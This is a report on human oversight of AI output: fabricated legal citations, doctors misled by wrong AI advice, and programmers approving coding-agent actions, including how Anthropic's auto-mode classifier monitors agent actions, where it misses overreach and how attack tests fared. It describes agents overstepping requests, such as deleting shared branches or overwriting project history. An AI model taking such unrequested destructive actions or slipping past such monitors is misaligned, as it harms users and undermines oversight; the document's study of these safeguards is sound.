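Some judges now require a separate certificate about AI. According to the blog Drug & Device Law (2026), Judge Cronan in New York makes filers certify that they personally reviewed the document's accuracy and describe in detail how they verified anything AI produced. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI* reported that around 40 judges outside the bankruptcy courts had AI orders. California and Texas have proposed rules that would require lawyers to verify, or vouch for, the citations they file. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for its region but decided against it.

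One objection is that lawyers already certify their filings. LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases, and the judge did not believe Lindsay's sworn account of checking. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand AI is unreliable and then file made-up citations anyway. This fits Skitka's finding that telling people to verify every instruction did not reduce their errors.

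Castel's April order was more effective because it required the lawyers to submit the text of the decisions. They still didn't check it, but it was so plainly wrong that the judge could see the problem. A product for human review could similarly require the reviewer to open or attach the source behind each claim, which leaves evidence that a ticked box does not.

The effect of fines is harder to judge. Lawyer cases rose steeply after *Mata*, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, quote an Indiana federal court's view that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." But lawyers' use of AI was spreading at the same time, and cases might have risen faster without the fines. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days, so a public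 rebuke does not always deter even the lawyer who receives it. In two of the 2026 orders, appeals courts wrote that the lawyers would probably, or might, have received lighter penalties if they had been open about the problem. That gives lawyers a reason to correct an error they have already filed, but little reason to check beforehand.

Automatic checkers don't depend on anyone's diligence. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in general use, and added 300 AI-written statements of what courts had decided. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, search legal databases and the web for each citation.

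| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% |
| Citation leads to a differently named case | 97.1% |
| Real case, misrepresented | 84.0% |
| Quotation does not match the text | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |

The wrong page numbers mostly got through because free databases often leave out official page numbers. People checking by hand can also lack access, since many decisions are available only from paid services.

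The detection rates are high, but courts would also need to know how often a checker wrongly flags sound citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) explains that about a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error, a proportion chosen to balance the test. Real filings would contain far fewer. If 10 citations in 1,000 were fake, and a checker caught all 10 but also flagged 5% of the sound ones, a clerk would get about 60 warnings, about 50 of them false, and might soon start ignoring them.

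### Whether cases are falling

Charlotin's quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. This is the only sign of improvement in the overall numbers, and part of it may reflect delays in adding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Yet the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so roughly 230 older cases were added later. If the recent quarters grow in the same way, some of the decline will disappear.

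Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall. A Nature report summarised in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* supports this. It found that the newest models almost never cite academic sources that do not exist. But Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting requests and found that the rate of false citations did not fall steadily. The rate for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, was 6.57%, higher than for the best earlier model. People representing themselves are likely to use free versions, and many lawyers may too.

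If better models explain the fall, lawyers may be checking no more than before. None of these counts compares courts that require certificates with courts that do not, or lawyers before and after a fine, so there is no good evidence that certificates or fines have reduced cases.

The counts also include only errors that an opponent or judge noticed and that the court mentioned in a decision Charlotin found. Many state trial court decisions never reach a searchable database. The errors are also getting harder to notice. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law, as Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. A lawyer who confirms only that a case exists will miss these.

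Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. A court could estimate the rate of nonexistent citations by checking a random sample of citations from all its filings. Courts already supervise the sampling of documents in lawsuits, which "Reviewing a random sample of outputs" covers.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

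The consultancy Deloitte made a similar mistake in 2025, in a report for which an Australian government department paid about A$440,000. The report misspelled a Federal Court judge's name and attributed words to her that she never wrote. It also cited academic papers that did not exist, according to the newsletter writer Dustin Cole in *Why Do AI Models Hallucinate?*. Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to a partial refund, according to press coverage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

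A government department that buys a report has no opposing lawyer with a motive to look up the footnotes, so errors like these probably go unnoticed more often than errors in a court filing. The firm also bore the penalty, whereas courts often sanction the lawyer who signed. Other consultancies' reports have since had similar errors. In May 2026 EY pulled a report in which 16 of 27 citations were fabricated, misattributed or broken, and in June KPMG withdrew one after an outside analysis found that only 5 of its 45 citations checked out.

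## Doctors given wrong AI advice

A lawyer can look up a doubtful citation in minutes, but a radiologist who doubts an AI system's reading of a scan often can't settle the question on the spot, because the answer may come only from a biopsy or a later scan. The main check is to look at the same image again, after already seeing what the AI suggested.

### Mammograms with invented AI ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on next steps, such as a biopsy. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

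| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists correctly judged only 45.5% of the images that came with a wrong suggestion, though this figure is rough because there were only five of them. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study, Dratsch said it was surprising that the AI's judgments affected even highly experienced readers.

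The fall from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm of wrong advice, because every image came with a suggestion and part of the gap may reflect how much the right suggestions helped. The system was also simulated, and the researchers chose which images it would misrate. A real system's mistakes would come from its own weaknesses, and might fall on images that radiologists also find hard or on ones where the mistake is obvious.

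A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a product that misrated 30% of its images. The frequent mistakes gave the radiologists more chances to grow suspicious, so in a clinic they might follow a rare mistake even more readily. But rare mistakes would do less harm in total. If the inexperienced group behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would rate about 77% of images correctly, compared with about 62% at an error rate of 30%.

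*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which the same nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that was not there. Inexperienced readers judged such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

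When the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist has no prompt to look again, whereas a false alarm points to something they can inspect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. The median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. The students in Skitka's study made the same error of omission when their automated aid gave no alert.

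Dratsch suggested showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Doctors, like lawyers, are already accountable. Later experiments tested confidence displays and explanations.

### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ChatGPT's recommendations, ordinary reference sources, or both. Half of the doctors got GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

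Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

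Only three of the six cases contained errors, so an average over all six understates the effect of the flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, that advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the three with errors.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had it. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

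In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues tested whether accuracy cues help doctors who are given wrong AI advice. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

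This is one of the more encouraging results, but the two cues came together, so it is unclear which one worked. The ratings also depend on other models detecting the error. The researchers inserted these errors by hand, so there was no particular reason for other models to make them too. Other models may also make the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, in which case the traffic light would stay green.

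Less experienced doctors again seem more vulnerable to wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of 150 breast-imaging assessments when the language model's risk estimate was right, and in 67.3% of another 150 when it was deliberately wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell among residents early in training but held steady among the more advanced ones.

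### Errors in drafted messages

Many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which doctors edit before sending. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises Biro and colleagues' (2025) simulation of this task. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained false statements or harmful omissions.

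On average, the doctors left two-thirds of the flawed drafts uncorrected. Each of the four was left uncorrected by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor fixed them all. Yet 90% of participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. High ratings from reviewers are therefore poor evidence that review is working.

Omissions are hard to catch when editing a draft, because every sentence in it may be true. A doctor writing from scratch has to think about what the patient needs to know, but a doctor reading a finished reply may judge only what it says. Biro and colleagues didn't vary how doctors wrote their replies, so this is only a possible explanation.

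The simulation was small and no real patient was waiting for an answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in live pilots seldom used the drafts, which nearly always needed editing. Researchers often measure how much doctors change, but a doctor can shorten a draft and soften its tone without checking any of the facts. A hospital that counts edits therefore learns little about how many errors doctors miss.

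### Lists and explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the advice matters. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 real cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series. Each case came with a short description and a CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed their answers instead of choosing from options.

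The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which has since been superseded. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a second saw five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. The table gives a range where the result depended on whether the explanation was correct.

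| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's own accuracy** | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| **Radiologists' gain over working alone** | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| **Followed the AI when it was right** | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly more than chance. The ranked list did badly, although doctors are used to thinking in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so radiologists stop considering anything else. The AI was also wrong on more cases in that format, and the wrong answer may have been especially tempting in some of them.

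Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have had an advantage over the single diagnosis because radiologists followed more of the right advice, and because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. Among cases where the AI was either right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning made no significant difference. The written explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not help people reject bad advice either.

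Spitzer and colleagues also cite work in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses, but had little effect when doctors saw them afterwards. This complicates the case for making people decide before they see any advice, which "Extra steps before accepting an AI answer" covers.

### A live assistant in the consultation

In a real consultation, unlike a written case, the doctor has to decide what to ask while still working out the diagnosis. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to the conversation and shows a changing list of diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o.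 A computer randomly decided whether the doctor would see the assistant in each consultation, and it was shown in 140 of the 260.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The right diagnosis was listed first in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

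To measure over-reliance, the researchers also ran the assistant in the background when doctors couldn't see it, and counted how often those doctors reached its wrong diagnosis on their own. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) for doctors who didn't see it. The doctors would therefore probably have made many of the 29 mistakes anyway.

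The adjusted difference was 17.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 36.8. The trial was too small to tell whether the assistant misled doctors often, occasionally or not at all, so the non-significant result is not evidence of safety.

When the assistant was right, doctors who could see it put the correct diagnosis first 82% of the time, compared with 64% for those who couldn't. When it was wrong, the published counts imply that these figures were 12% and 30%. The assistant thus seems to have raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about the same amount when it was wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this looks like poor discrimination, although the wrong-advice figures come from only 6 and 14 correct diagnoses.

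The assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as hard if doctors without the assistant did badly on it, so some cases will have looked hard only because a few doctors happened to do badly. Accuracy on those cases would have risen with or without AI. The researchers treat these results as hypotheses to test.

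The paper's author affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, though the people who judged the diagnoses did not know whether the doctor had seen its suggestions. The doctors in the comparison group couldn't use reference sources either, so the trial probably makes the assistant look more helpful than it would be in a normal clinic. Any product team could still copy the trial's use of hidden suggestions by running the AI silently on a random share of cases, which would show how often people make the same mistakes without it.

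### Losing the skill to work without AI

Doctors who use AI for long enough may become worse at working without it. Researchers have looked for this effect in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several centres introduced an AI detection tool. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the tool was introduced, in an analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI might reduce doctors' detection rate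 when they work without it.

This was an observational study, so it can show that detection fell after the tool arrived but not that the tool caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, and that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare these doctors with similar ones who did not get the tool over the same period.

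Even if AI caused the drop, the reason may be that doctors who expect the software to point out growths watch less closely on days without it. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A prospective Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, aimed to measure changes in skill directly. It used a slightly different measure, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This could miss a decline in spotting smaller polyps, where AI helps a good deal. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on skill inconsistent, because one observational study suggested a loss and a prospective trial found neither loss nor gain.

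The disagreement matters for any organisation that relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes, because those people may need practice they no longer get. "Testing reviewers with planted errors" describes a model of how much reviewing skill an organisation keeps.

An expert commenting to the Science Media Centre (2025) noted that some people would ask why a loss of skill matters if doctors with AI find more cancer, and replied that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how often the AI is available and how often it is wrong.

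### When right advice outweighs wrong advice

Most of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a doctor would normally meet, so they are a poor guide to whether AI helps patients. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $g$ the gain in accuracy from seeing right advice, and $h$ the loss from seeing wrong advice. The AI improves accuracy overall when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,h$$

In the Madrid trial, $g$ and $h$ were both about 18 points, so the assistant would raise first-choice accuracy if it was right more than about half the time. It was right in 62% of consultations. However, the formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, even though missing a heart attack is worse than missing a cold.

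*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised the chance of a correct decision tenfold, presumably measured in odds. Wrong advice also had a large effect, lowering accuracy below what people achieved alone.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from trials with real patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to mammogram reading with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Reading with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Specificity, the share of women without cancer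 whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

These totals account for any cancer that a radiologist overlooked because the AI didn't flag it. Radiologists may still have over-relied on the AI, but its help outweighed any harm this caused. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women received treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them.

Colonoscopy trials also found that doctors detected more adenomas while using AI. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which the adenoma detection rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and one of 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. If a clinic gained 9 to 14 points with AI and lost 6 points without it, the drop Budzyń and colleagues reported, it would find more adenomas overall once it used AI in roughly 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. This is only a rough guide because the clinics had very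 different starting rates. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap* reports that AI also leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps, and that no randomized trial has yet shown fewer colorectal cancers or deaths.

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In a randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done better by copying its answers. GPT-4 also outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. Both studies used written cases, which suit a language model better than real patients, who may forget to mention symptoms. But models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so doctors probably now lose more accuracy when they reject correct advice.

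Hospitals often don't know the value of $p$ for their own patients. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning system, already in clinical use, that was independently tested on how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without. It scored only 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sánchez therefore recommends measuring doctors' performance with and without AI instead of inferring a benefit from the model's accuracy.

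## Programmers approving a coding agent's actions

Like the lawyers and doctors in the earlier cases, programmers who use a coding agent have to judge what an AI has written, but they also have to judge what it is about to do. A coding agent works through a task in many steps, reading and editing files and running shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start a program, install software or delete a folder. Before a step that might do harm, the agent can stop and show a permission prompt, and the programmer allows or refuses the step.

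A bad command takes effect as soon as it runs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that its effects may never appear in the code the programmer reviews afterwards, since a command can delete data or expose a password without changing the program. Permission prompts also come much more often than legal briefs or mammograms, so programmers are likely to develop approval fatigue, paying less attention as they answer many similar requests.

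### From a prompt for every action to automatic checks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who tired of this could click "don't ask again", write rules that approved a type of command in advance, or start the program with the prompts switched off.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions instead of the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that it was at first available only on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August, and in late October Anthropic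 began extending it to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Anthropic justified the change partly with records of how people had responded to the prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of them.

| What users did | Share |
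|---|---|
| **Approved a permission prompt** | 97% of prompts |
| **Rejected a plan that Claude proposed** | 39% of plans |
| **Had written a standing permission for shell commands** | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| **Had switched prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands** | 62% of users |
| **Began with prompts switched off** | 25% of interactive sessions |

As with any acceptance rate, the 97% doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because most commands are probably safe.

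The standing permissions are better evidence that people had stopped checking. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed every command run through a programming language such as Python, which is much the same because a Python program can do almost anything on the machine. In June 2026 the share of users with a standing permission was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

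Some of these users may have been running the agent on an isolated machine, where a mistake does little damage. Others may have been supervising it by watching and interrupting instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic usage data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so at least some of them were watching it work.

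The rejected plans show that people do scrutinise some requests. In plan mode, Claude studies the task and writes a proposal before it edits any files. A user who rejects the plan can tell Claude what to change, so a rejection is often an ordinary step in working out what to build rather than a sign that the user caught something dangerous. Plans are also easier to judge than commands, because users know what they wanted.

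To judge a command, a user has to work out what it will do to the computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents handling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt asking to run a script may give only the script's name, so the user has to open the file to find out what it does.

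### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. "Testing reviewers with planted errors" covers the use of planted errors like this one as a standing test.

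The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

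Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding an average tester to the classifier would have gained less than one percentage point, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. The drop in testers' refusals is the experiment's most direct evidence of approval fatigue, though each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it compares different people. If the command appeared at a random point in the session, fatigue probably explains the drop. But if testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop reflects differences between testers.

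Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have been used to clicking "yes" in their ordinary work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment. Shorter sessions or more breaks wouldn't address any of these causes.

### How far the result carries over to real work

The test environment is the main reason to doubt the 13.6% figure. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and approving everything is the quickest way to finish a paid task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those asked about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. About 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Approving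 a destructive command on a throwaway system may be sensible, so developers working on their own code would probably refuse more often than the testers did.

Other features of the design should have made the testers look better. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake by an agent may look like a reasonable next step. Anthropic reported how often the testers caught the dangerous command, but not how often they refused safe ones.

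People did much better in an experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people read a plain-language description of each action, then approved or refused it. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

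Most of that group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach but which many travellers would welcome. They blocked about 68% of the other overreaching actions. This was also a simulation in which nobody could lose anything, so low stakes alone don't explain a detection rate as low as 13.6%. The number and wording of the prompts probably matter too, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much.

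Yan's results are less encouraging about sending only suspicious actions to a person. For a second group of 44 participants, an AI model let routine actions through and referred ten to each participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time. The prompts described each action in the same neutral words that the first group saw.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, and participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison with this group is a little weaker than the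 others.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

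These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would have occurred in about 6 of every 10,000 manually approved sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

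Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wanted more independent confirmation. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, and its customers get more work out of the agent when it stops less often.

The case for auto mode depends on what it replaces. For the quarter of sessions that began with no approval prompts, almost any check is an improvement. Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that the change was "arguably a regression" for a developer who reads every command. Anthropic's experiment suggests that such developers are uncommon, but it doesn't show how common they are among people who look after live systems.

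### What auto mode checks

Auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. The agent can read and search files in the project without a check. It can also make most edits there unchecked, because the user can see and undo them through the project's version history. Narrow standing permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check. Most other actions go to the classifier, including most shell commands and anything that reaches the internet.

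The classifier checks actions against a list of block rules, which cover mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data outside the company, releasing software to live systems and switching off security logging, among other actions. It also compares the action with what the user asked for. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old side versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server. The classifier would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

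The first version had two stages. A fast filter gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking, and a slower stage reasoned through whatever the filter flagged. The table shows how each stage performed in Anthropic's tests in March.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 ordinary staff actions** | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| **Let through, of 52 real overreaching actions** | 6.6% | 17% |
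| **Let through, of 1,000 simulated data leaks** | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure because the 52 actions came from real sessions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Auto mode's 11% miss rate in the August experiment isn't evidence of improvement, because people chose clearly dangerous commands for that test.

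In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

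False alarms are much less of a burden here than in the citation checker discussed under "Lawyers who filed citations that do not exist", where a clerk has to look into every warning. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm uses some computing time but doesn't need anyone's attention.

Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Approving the action switches auto mode back on. The user may get this request hours into a task that they haven't been following, and Yan's second group approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had referred to them. Anthropic could test whether Claude Code users do the same by recording how they respond to requests to approve actions that the classifier has blocked.

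In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review changes to live systems themselves. An experiment in which people caught one dangerous command in seven gives some reason to doubt this advice. But a developer who switches to manual approval for one delicate job sees fewer prompts and expects them to matter. Salerno and colleagues found that 77% of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Nobody has yet repeated the 1,053-tester experiment with manual approval limited to a single delicate job.

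*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some Anthropic customers who follow this advice. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto approves each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, because a mistake could be catastrophic. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they show sensible rather than typical practice.

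### What other coding tools do

OpenAI's Codex also lets users choose between human and automatic approval, and it runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what they can reach. *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported on a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of attacks that try to turn an agent against its user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

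The gap between the companies is weak evidence about which approval system is better. Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% with no checks, so most of the gap comes from the models. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic review soon after the test. The more useful comparison is within Codex, where the automatic reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds.

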